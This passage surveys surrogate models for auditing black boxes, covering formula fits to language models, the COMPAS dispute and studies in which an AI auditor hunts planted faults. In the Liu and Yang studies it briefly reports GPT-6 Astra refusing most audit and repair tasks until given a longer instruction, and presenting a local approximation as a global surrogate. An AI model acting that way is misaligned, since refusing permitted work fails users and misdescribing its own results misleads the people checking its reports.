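However, the formulas describe the forces the model produced after extra training, not its orbit predictions. The model may have predicted orbits well without using forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found support for this and traced the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with no initial relation between neighbouring bins. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. Given a long history of positions,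 their transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When given only the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that correspond to Newtonian forces.

A neural surrogate fitted to the same force predictions might have matched them better. But the auditor would have had to think to test whether its output depended on distance, whereas anyone who reads the formulas can see that distance is missing.

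### Replacing layers of a language model

Formulas are hard to fit to language models because the models have so many inputs. *SymTorch* tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in which each of the 28 layers contains a block that turns 1,536 numbers into 1,536 new ones. That is far too many for a formula search, so *SymTorch* compressed the inputs to 32 combined numbers and the outputs to 8, then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs.

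The table shows the resulting increase in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, and it was 10.8 for the original model.

| Layers changed | Compression, original block kept | Compression and formulas | Block skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 2.55 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 10.06 | 6.38 | 9.26 |

For the layers in the table, compression accounts for essentially all of the loss. Replacing the original block with formulas adds nothing, and with several layers changed the formulas do better than the block, presumably because PySR fitted them to the compressed numbers. Some layers that the table leaves out are exceptions. In the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while compression with formulas raised it by 1,982.

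The formulas may contribute little, though. In the one-layer case, skipping the block worsens the model's score by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas worsens it by 0.44, so the formulas preserve only about a fifth of what the block contributes. With four layers replaced, the model ran 9.8% faster and used 10.7% less memory, which makes the formulas useful as emulators. They are weak as explanations because each formula takes in combinations of 1,536 internal numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Someone who wants a readable formula for a language model would first have to find a few meaningful quantities that the model's output depends on.

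### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

A more common approach is to study an open language model, whose weights are public, and hope that the findings apply to a closed one. This stretches the definition of a surrogate, since nobody fits the open model to the closed one's outputs. The comparison of eleven models by Chlenski and colleagues, discussed earlier in connection with fidelity, shows how well this approach works. The closed models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the open ones were versions of Llama and Qwen. The table lists the two median squared correlations given earlier alongside those from the other tests. The tests in the lower four rows require access to a model's internals, so at least one model in each pair is open.

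| What the test compares | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Change in log-odds when one sentence is removed | 0.45 |
| Change in log-odds when one word is removed | 0.17 |
| Attention (the weight a model gives each part of the text) | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change when a sentence is removed | 0.84 |
| How far that change points towards "yes" or "no" | 0.20 |
| One model's attention against the other's change in log-odds | 0.002 |

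The models attend to the same parts of a passage, and deleting text changes their answers by similar amounts, but often in different directions. High agreement on attention is therefore no reason to trust an open model's explanation of a closed one. Attention barely predicts which sentences affect the other model's answer (last row).

Part of the gap between the top two rows comes from pooling questions whose true answer is yes with those whose true answer is no, as in the single pair of models described earlier. Median agreement on log-odds was 0.50 for the yes questions and 0.41 for the no questions, while median agreement on the changes was 0.43 for both. The models' answers are less alike than the first row suggests, so the contrast between shared answers and different reasons is also smaller.

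An open model can still be useful in particular cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support, Qwen was right 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and a simple rule of picking the sentence with the most words in common with the question reached 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not predict whether it would be right about GPT-4o.

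The tests need log-odds from both models, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them. The results also cover only questions with a fixed set of answers and may not hold for open-ended writing.

### Choosing between them

A formula is the better surrogate when the black box has perhaps a dozen or fewer named inputs, its output changes smoothly, and a formula that the intended readers can follow closely matches that output on new inputs. A formula is especially useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for, or when other people need to check the result by hand.

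A neural surrogate is better than a formula for text, images or hundreds of inputs. It also suits an auditor who has specific requirements to test and can use a verifier. The same is true for an auditor who needs to reproduce individual decisions closely, for example to estimate how many applicants a policy change would affect. If the black box is a closed language model, an open model may serve as the surrogate, but only for the kinds of question on which someone has measured the agreement between the two.

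If the developer lets the auditor run a verifier on the original network, the auditor needs neither surrogate for the questions the verifier can answer.

An auditor can often fit both a formula and a neural network to the same queries and use the network as a benchmark for the formula. If the network reaches an R² of 0.99 on new inputs and the formula reaches 0.93, the formula is missing behaviour that could be learned from those queries, and the auditor can look for it in the cases where the two surrogates differ most. If both reach 0.93, a longer formula is unlikely to help much, but more queries might.

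A network can also help when only a few queries are available. *SymTorch* trained one on ten temperature readings from a simulated rod, queried it at 5,000 points and recovered sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t), where x is position and t is time. The true solution is sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t). That network had the heat equation built into its training, but an auditor of a credit model has no such equation. Without one, the formula will reproduce the network's errors between the queried points, so the auditor should set aside some queries to the black box for testing the formula.

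## What an auditor may conclude from a surrogate

If a surrogate's formula contains the term 0.8 · age and age appears nowhere else, its output rises with age. The auditor usually wants to claim that the black box's output rises with age too, but this can be false even when the surrogate and the black box agree closely. A long dispute about COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use, depended on this inference.

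### From the formula to the black box

The step needs three things:

- The formula has to match the black box on the inputs that the claim is about, including those of any group it mentions. A claim about changing a person's age needs test cases in which only age changes.
- The formula has to be able to express the feature. A weighted sum can't show a reversal, such as debt raising the risk for some applicants and lowering it for others, so finding none there reveals nothing about the black box.
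- Other formulas that fit equally well have to agree on the point. If half of them contain age and half don't, finding age in one of them means little.

Claims that an input doesn't matter are the hardest to support. For example, a formula may omit postcode because the black box ignores it, but also because postcode affects very few people, the size limit left no room for it, or a correlated input took its place.

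### Equal fidelity, different inputs

Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score

f = 0.5a + 0.5b,

where a is the number of missed payments and b is the share of the credit limit in use. Both are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and among real applicants their correlation is 0.9. The auditor limits the search to three nodes.

The two best formulas are 0.95 · a and 0.95 · b. The variance of f is 0.95, and each formula accounts for 0.95² = 0.9025 of it, so both have an R² of 0.9025/0.95 = 0.95. Missed payments (a) and credit use (b) matter equally, but a reader who saw only one formula would conclude that the input it omits doesn't matter.

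As in the earlier example of income and rent, changing one input alone exposes the mistake. Raising b by 1 raises the black box's output by 0.5, while the first formula predicts no change and the second predicts 0.95. With two more nodes, the search could find the exact formula, (a + b)/2, but an auditor can't count on a slightly larger formula being exact for a real model.

### Refitting the same black box

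An auditor can get some idea of how arbitrary a formula is by refitting it on slightly different data. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that an interpretation of a surrogate tree is suspect if small changes in the data change the tree a lot. They query the black box to generate many more examples, until a refitted tree would probably make the same splits.

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained a random forest on the records of 961 breast lesions and searched 100 times for a formula that approximated it. The forest stayed fixed, but each search used 1,000 newly generated patients. The formulas could use only addition and multiplication. The most common formula, which appeared in 66 runs, used two features of the lesion and whether the patient was 60 or over. At least 21 runs produced a formula with no age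 term, so an auditor who ran the search once could easily have concluded that the forest ignored age.

Their remedy is to calculate how many queries would make the choice repeatable. Let d be the gap in average error between the best formula and a rival, and let σ be the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference. For a new sample to favour the same formula with 95% probability, the number of queries n must exceed

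2 · 1.645² · σ² / d².

With σ = 0.2 and a gap of d = 0.01, that is about 2,200 queries. Halving the gap raises the number to about 8,700. The full method accounts for all the rival formulas together and stops at 100,000 queries. It increased the number of runs that produced the most common formula for the lesions from 66 to 83, though at least 11 runs still left age out. On a second breast-cancer dataset, the most common formula's share of runs rose from 48% to 95%.

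More queries make the choice of formula repeatable without making it right. If the lender's model were 0.51a + 0.49b, the formula with a would fit very slightly better than the one with b. Given enough queries, nearly every run would return a formula without b. The auditor should therefore also look at the formulas that fit almost as well.

### ProPublica's regressions

ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 as low risk. The reporters couldn't query the software, so they matched the scores to public criminal records.

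ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents two logistic regressions that predict whether a defendant scored medium or high instead of low. One covers the general score (6,172 defendants) and the other covers the score for violent offences (4,020). Both are surrogates because ProPublica fitted them to the COMPAS scores. The table gives the main coefficients on the log-odds scale.

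| Input | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 | 0.659 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 3.146 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 | −1.742 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.138 |
| Female | 0.221 | −0.729 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.311 | −0.164 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 | 0.934 |
| Constant | −1.526 | −2.243 |

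From these, ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher general score, and 77% more likely to get a higher violent score. Those percentages apply to a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge, with no priors and no later offence. The constant of −1.526 gives such a man a 17.9% chance of a medium or high general score if he is white, and the race coefficient raises this to 25.9%, or 1.45 times as high, if he is black. For men with ten priors, the same coefficient gives chances of 76% for white men and 84% for black men, a relative difference of only 10%.

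The row for new offences shows how little a coefficient may reveal about how a model works. COMPAS scored these people before they committed the new offences, so it can't have used them. Yet the coefficient is larger than the one for race and more than ten times its own standard error. Presumably later offending is a proxy for questionnaire answers that ProPublica didn't have, and race could be one too.

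ProPublica's main article, "Machine Bias", states that race is not one of the 137 COMPAS questions. The regressions support the claim that black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories. To claim that COMPAS itself responds to race, or to stand-ins for race other than age and criminal record, an auditor would also have to show that what holds for the surrogate holds for the model.

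ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants.

### The curve for age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the further step fails because the regressions have the wrong form for age. ProPublica sorted ages into three broad bins. (The preprint, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), wrongly described ProPublica's age term as a straight line, which the published article corrects.)

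Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, wrote a guide for practitioners that defines the violent score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales built from questionnaire answers. Only the two age terms lower the score. So people at their first arrest, with the least risky answers to everything else, should form the bottom edge of a plot of score against age, and that edge should be a straight line if the guide is right.

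The edge is curved. In the fit by Rudin and colleagues, the violent score, before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, falls by 0.205 a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 a year until about 34, by 0.040 until about 48, and by 0.026 after that.

ProPublica's age bins could produce a false effect of race in its regression. The median age in the data was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On the fitted curve, a 27-year-old scores 0.42 higher than a 33-year-old with the same history. Both ages fall in the same bin, so some of that difference can appear in the regression as an effect of race. The size of the false effect depends on the age gap between the groups within each bin, which can't be determined from the medians.

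Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. The table shows the typical error of each method.

| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
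| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

They conclude that race doesn't improve the predictions, and hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. But including race lowers the error in all eight comparisons, by 2% to 3%, and a small drop in average error can hide a sizeable shift in the predictions.

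If half the defendants are black, race is unrelated to the other inputs, and being black is associated with a constant shift s in the score, then including race lowers the mean squared error by s²/4. For the linear model of the general score, the drop is 0.573² − 0.562² = 0.0125, so s is about 0.22. On the fitted curve for the general score, a defendant in their twenties would score higher by the same amount if they were four years younger. The calculation is rough, but a shift of 0.22 is hard to call negligible.

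An accurate surrogate that contains race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race. This is Rudin and colleagues' broader objection to ProPublica, and it doesn't depend on the age curve. Their data had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education, and race could be standing in for those. They point to a separate analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who considered all the models of a given type that approximate COMPAS well and looked for the ones that rely on race the most and the least. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting one coefficient.

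### Replies and open questions

In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answer a response from Northpointe. The company had called the equation in its guide a "clearly informal description" and written that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age, as they had conjectured. Northpointe's response also means that anyone who took the published equation literally had the wrong form.

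Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. Using charges, they had found that the scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. When they switched to arrests, a somewhat clearer pattern appeared. An input in the wrong form can look unimportant, and their analysis had a version of this problem, which they had also found in ProPublica's work.

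The two sides also disputed how many inputs COMPAS has. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company, now called equivant, objects to the figure of 137 because most of those items assess a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26. The lower count weakens one of Rudin's arguments against complicated scores, that typing errors are common. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 23% of forms with 26.

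Other researchers drew further conclusions from much the same data. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) summarises a study by the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who attributed roughly 60% of the violent score to age. Rudin and colleagues object that this study used only linear models and lacked the same questionnaire answers. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, concludes that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and failed to show racial bias. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem with ProPublica's two-year data files, so anyone repeating the analysis should use the original records.

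The finding of a gap in false alarms has held up better, though its meaning is disputed. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the gap grew when the reporters used the cut-off Northpointe had suggested. Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule based only on age, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, also gives a false-alarm rate about 10 points higher for black defendants. COMPAS's gap is about 22 points, so age alone doesn't obviously account for all of it.

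Outsiders still don't know the weights, the exact treatment of age, or how much the answers about work and education add to the racial gap. They also can't explain some individual scores. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges got the lowest possible violence score. Rudin and colleagues suspect a data error but acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

All these researchers worked from files of past scores. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. If so, an agency could trace the age curve by scoring 53 copies of one questionnaire that differ only in current age, from 18 to 70, with age at first arrest held fixed. It could find the effect of a question about work in the same way.

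The answer might not hold for every agency, because COMPAS adjusts its final scores to the local population. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 report on a jail in New Mexico, calls for continual revalidation because jail populations change over time.

### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

For Rudin, the COMPAS dispute is one example of a general mistake. The argument goes roughly like this:

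1. An explanation that isn't the model itself must differ from the model somewhere.
2. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. People who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.
3. When the data consist of meaningful, named inputs, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use simple models directly.

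The first premise is true, but it doesn't rule out much. The formula 0.95 · a gives the wrong output for nearly every applicant, yet it correctly shows that missed payments raise the lender's risk score.

The second premise is convincing for a defendant or a judge who receives only an explanation. It is much weaker for an auditor with query access, who can run any case through both models and check whether their outputs match. The auditor can also test the stated reasons by changing one input at a time.

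Rudin supports the third premise from considerable experience. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data helped much more than the choice of algorithm. The three arrest rules that matched COMPAS also support the premise. Rudin had not met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but allows that one may exist. The evidence is strongest for tables of named inputs, where formula surrogates also work best. This is a problem for surrogates, because where a short formula describes the black box well, a short formula fitted to real outcomes may be able to replace it.

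Rudin's conclusion is meant for people who choose or regulate models. Rudin proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. An outside auditor can't impose either rule, and people already refused by the black box are still owed an explanation of it. But an auditor with data on real outcomes could compare the black box's accuracy with that of interpretable models and publish the results alongside the surrogate.

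Rudin also suggests calling most so-called explanations "summaries of predictions". For example, "Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants in the same age band with the same number of priors" is a summary, because it describes the scores but not how COMPAS computes them.

### Idealised models

Some philosophers reply that a model can be false and still help people understand something. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the law still explains why heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher argues that surrogates can work the same way. On this view, a surrogate succeeds if its idealised picture of the black box helps the people concerned understand why the system made its decision.

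Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares small surrogates, such as short rule lists, to the toy models of the natural and social sciences. Both leave out most of the detail to show what a few factors do. Páez notes that a toy model represents something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model. This difference favours the auditor, who with query access can change one input and rerun the black box, as an economist can't do with a recession.

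Calling a surrogate an idealisation doesn't make it a good one. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) accepts that science doesn't demand strict truth, and looks for what separates useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. One example is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but let nitrogen from farms spread much farther. The limit didn't last, because it put too much of the blame on farms.

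The gas law and the nitrogen model are both false, so the difference between them is plausibly whether their errors matter to the question being asked. The nitrogen model's 5 km limit might do little harm in an estimate of pollution beside a motorway, but it ruins a comparison between roads and farms. Similarly, the earlier formula that left out a lender's penalty on 5% of applicants is unsuitable for judging whether the lender treats applicants equally.

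So the reply works for some claims and not for others, and an auditor can't tell which from the formula alone. Physicists know from experiments that the gas law breaks down at high pressure. An auditor has to find the surrogate's limits by querying the black box.

### Who should fit the surrogate

Whoever chooses which surrogate to show can choose a flattering one. Auditors should therefore fit their own surrogate on inputs they choose, and check each claim they draw from it against the black-box system. If the vendor supplies a formula, auditors can treat it as a list of claims to test.

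The queries should follow from the claim:

| Claim read from the formula | Queries to the black box | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Credit use doesn't matter | Change only credit use in many real cases | The output moves |
| Risk always rises with debt | Raise only debt, in small steps, from varied starting points | The output falls at any step |
| The effect of debt reverses above a certain income | Raise debt for applicants just below and just above that income | The output moves the same way on both sides |
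| Age matters only through a threshold at 25 | Change only age, one year at a time | The output moves anywhere else |

A single counterexample refutes any of the first three claims as a general statement, if the case is realistic and the black box gives the same answer when the auditor repeats the query. Confirming them takes more work. If the auditor alters credit use in 300 randomly chosen cases and the output never changes, they can be 95% confident that it would change in fewer than 1% of such cases. The auditor should report that limit instead of stating that the model ignores credit use.

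An auditor who can't query the model, as ProPublica couldn't, can still publish patterns in the scores, together with the range of surrogates that fit about equally well. They can't support claims about how the model works until someone is able to query it.

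## Whether surrogates help auditors find faults

Checking an auditor's claims one at a time shows whether they are right, but not how many faults the auditor missed. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real system, so researchers put a known error into a working model, give the model to an auditor without mentioning the error, and count how often the auditor reports it. They also need to include some models with no planted error, because an auditor who called every model faulty would otherwise score well.

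The most relevant test is in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the study whose fidelity scores came up earlier. The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, not a person.

### Twenty-four faulty stroke models

The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained models on the earlier patients, using 25 inputs such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. They used logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) and an explainable boosting machine (one curve per input, plus terms for a few pairs of inputs). They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, which made eight clean models.

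They then made three faulty copies of each clean model f by adding an error δ to its log-odds:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x).

- For an under-predicted group, δ is −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision.
- For a reversed risk factor, δ is −2 · (f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with the factor at a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness raises a patient's log-odds from 0.4 to 1.2, δ is −1.6 and the faulty model gives −0.4.
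- For an implausible step, δ is +1.0 or −1.0 above some cut-off, such as a blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. It could only query the models, by writing code that a tool ran. Its task was to produce a surrogate formula, a list of problems, and a list of relationships that a doctor wouldn't expect. The prompt didn't mention planted faults, but it named the three kinds of problem to look for, which is a substantial hint. A program judged the output by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first session.

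### A formula with 128 terms

Each formula was the sum of a constant, weighted inputs, weighted products of two inputs, and weighted hinges. A hinge is max(x − k, 0), which is zero until x reaches k and then rises in a straight line.

GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a mean R² of 0.976 on the later patients, against 0.959 for an analyst's formulas. The typical gap on the log-odds scale was 0.126 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.186 for the analyst. However, the analyst's method refitted the same 42 terms to every model. A person who studied each model and added terms where the fit was poor might have done better.

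GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products. If another 25 are plain weighted inputs and the rest are hinges, the expression tree has about 870 nodes, over three times as many as the small neural network written out earlier. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician couldn't read such a formula at a glance, and that a shorter one would lose some fidelity.

The formula is easier to read than its number of terms suggests. Only four of the 25 inputs take more than two values: age, blood pressure, hours since the stroke, and the number of deficits that nobody could assess. Nearly all the hinges must describe these four, because a hinge on a yes-or-no input does no more than a plain weight. Someone could draw the hinges as four curves and list the other 21 inputs' weights beside them. The 25 or so products would still make the formula hard to read, because they change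 what the curves and weights mean for particular patients.

A program has no such difficulty with the length. It can compare all 128 terms with the model on thousands of patients almost instantly.

### Faults caught and false leads

GPT-6 Astra reported the planted fault in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest reversal, in a risk factor with an average effect of 0.29. The other reversals involved average effects of at least 0.44, and the group and step faults all had shifts of 1.0, so the test gives little evidence about small faults.

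One of the reversals affected only unconscious patients, and the auditor caught it in all three sessions even though these patients made up about 1% of the training data. An auditor with query access can test the system on as many made-up unconscious patients as it likes.

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script to search for faults through queries, and it found all 24. They knew which three kinds of fault to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, an auditor who knows what to look for may not need a language model.

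GPT-6 Astra also reported a great many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. The check asked whether the model behaved as reported on average, with an effect of at least 0.25 for a group or a step. Many reports described something smaller, or something true only of certain patients. Liu and Yang sorted the failures afterwards:

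| Kind of problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Present but small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Most of the failures were small steps in the tree-based models, whose outputs move in steps by design. The median step was 0.15, which changes the odds by about 16%. These reports were accurate but mostly not worth making. The claims that a risk factor worked backwards are more worrying. More than half of them matched nothing the program could find in the model, compared with 9% of the steps, and a clinician would probably take such a claim more seriously than a small step.

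In the sessions that caught the planted fault, it was nearly always the first problem listed. On the clean models, 21 of 24 sessions also listed at least one problem, and the first one passed the check in only six. The order of the list therefore helps only if the auditor already knows the model is faulty, because almost every model, faulty or clean, had a first problem to investigate.

The list of unexpected relationships did worse. GPT-6 Astra identified 601 in the clean models, and 68 (11%) held in patients who joined the trial later. Relationships between random pairs of inputs held 6% of the time. A conventional statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. A formula that faithfully describes a model also describes the noise the model has learned. When Liu and Yang first discarded the relationships that failed in the training data, the two methods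 performed about equally, at 33% and 30%.

### How much the formula contributed

The 69 catches came from the list of problems, not from the formula. GPT-6 Astra produced both in the same session from the same queries, and Liu and Yang ran no comparison sessions without a formula. The model may have found the faults by querying and written the formula separately.

In every session, GPT-6 Astra reported three planted groups that it can't have read off the formula. One consisted of patients aged 80 or over with a particular stroke syndrome. The permitted format had products of two inputs but no products involving a hinge, so no formula in that format could reproduce a shift that starts at 80 for those patients alone. The other two groups were each defined by three conditions, and a formula could likewise only approximate them.

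Surrogates did help the script, in a less obvious way. To measure whether a model treats a group differently, the script fits a simple surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the model's log-odds and adds a yes-or-no term for the group. The fault appears in the weight on that term, which estimates how far the model's output for the group departs from what the other inputs imply. Nobody has to read the surrogate, and it doesn't need high fidelity. An auditor looking for mistreated groups may find more by searching for disagreements between a simple formula and the black box than by studying a long formula that rarely disagrees with it.

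### Reading weights or sending queries

An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), comes closer to testing the formulas themselves. It used neural networks with 105 to 38,401 weights and simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises by 0.9 for each unit of an invented laboratory value above 6. A program then checked whether GPT-6 Astra's written formula included that relationship in the right direction and with at least half its strength in the network.

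When a tool for running calculations was available, the formulas contained the planted relationship in all 39 sessions. In 21 sessions on networks with nothing planted, no formula contained a false relationship of that kind. Whether the tool exposed the weights or only the predictions made no measurable difference. The test was easy, though, because the rise above 6 is exactly a hinge, which the formulas were allowed to use.

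Without the tool, GPT-6 Astra worked from the printed weights. It found the planted relationship in all 12 sessions on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found a planted interaction in only one of three sessions under the standard instruction. In the other two, it used a straight-line approximation around one typical patient and presented this local surrogate as a global one.

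Liu and Yang also tested a more realistic fault by training a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.6 too low. With the calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all six sessions and got the age limit almost exactly right. A script that fitted an additive surrogate and searched for cases where it differed from the network also found the group, in under a second, but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

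GPT-6 Astra refused 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when it had a one-sentence instruction and no access to the tool. One reason it gave was that a group's risk can't be called too low without a reference to compare it with. This is correct, and human auditors face the same difficulty. The refusals ended when a longer instruction told it to choose a sensible reference and name it.

Another study supports the idea that querying a system is an effective way to find faults. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to check whether small networks that screen radiotherapy requests followed four written rules. Working from the weights alone, the model identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks but cleared only two of five healthy ones without being pressed for an answer. Querying the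 networks found most kinds of fault faster, and comparing each network with the rules, which were available as code, caught every fault.

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make decisions by hidden rules. One language model saw ten decisions and wrote a rule in plain words as the surrogate, and another applied that rule to new cases. When the audited models gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools for looking inside them raised the surrogate's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other tools gave no reliable benefit.

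### Human reviewers

Researchers had tested people on models with planted faults some years earlier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling image classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the classifier's predictions, and heat maps of the pixels that had influenced each prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

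The testers firmly rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels, mostly because the predictions were visibly wrong rather than because of the heat maps. They were less sure about a classifier that had learned to judge by the background. The heat maps highlighted the background, yet the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some testers recommended the classifier.

The closest human test of a readable surrogate, rather than a heat map, is in Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019). They built a bail model from if-then rules that used race and gender, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three surrogate rule sets, which matched 97% to 99% of the model's decisions.

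| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race and gender | 10% |
| Surrogate without race, gender or the most relevant criminal history | 70% |
| Surrogate without race and gender, with that criminal history | 88% |

Each version had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is very large. The students objected to race and gender when they could see them, but could not tell when a surrogate left them out. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed two of the surrogates to mislead, but someone searching for a surrogate in good faith could drop the same inputs by accident.

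More information doesn't necessarily help either. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested 83 people with a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass (*“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*). Some participants saw little more than a candidate's profile and the prediction. Others also saw accurate but unhelpful information, such as the model's overall accuracy and charts of the candidate's scores. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more. No one fully worked out the model's rule.

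That model can be written as 1 − B · M, where B is 1 for a Black candidate and M is 1 for a man. The formula has five nodes, and most people would see its fault after a one-line explanation. The participants never saw this formula, so the study is evidence against padding an explanation but not against using short formulas.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the fault. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked online workers whether the training data had a defect in which the average age replaced the true age of some high earners. Workers who saw LIME's weights were right 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw an additive model's curves and 41% for those who saw only predictions.

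LIME did much better on another question, whether a model's output would rise if one input rose. Workers with LIME were right 69% of the time, compared with 41% to 49% for those with other explanations or none. In a local weighted sum like LIME's, the sign of the input's weight gives the answer. Readers can also work it out from a formula, though they may have to do some algebra first.

### The missing test

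No study appears to have given human auditors a closed-form surrogate of a black box and counted the planted faults they caught. In the closest work with formulas, *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), 23 people with doctorates or studying for them rated how similar a fitted equation was to the true one, but they could see the true equation. The apartment-price experiments described earlier showed people the model's own formula rather than a surrogate, and seeing it made them worse at correcting an absurd price.

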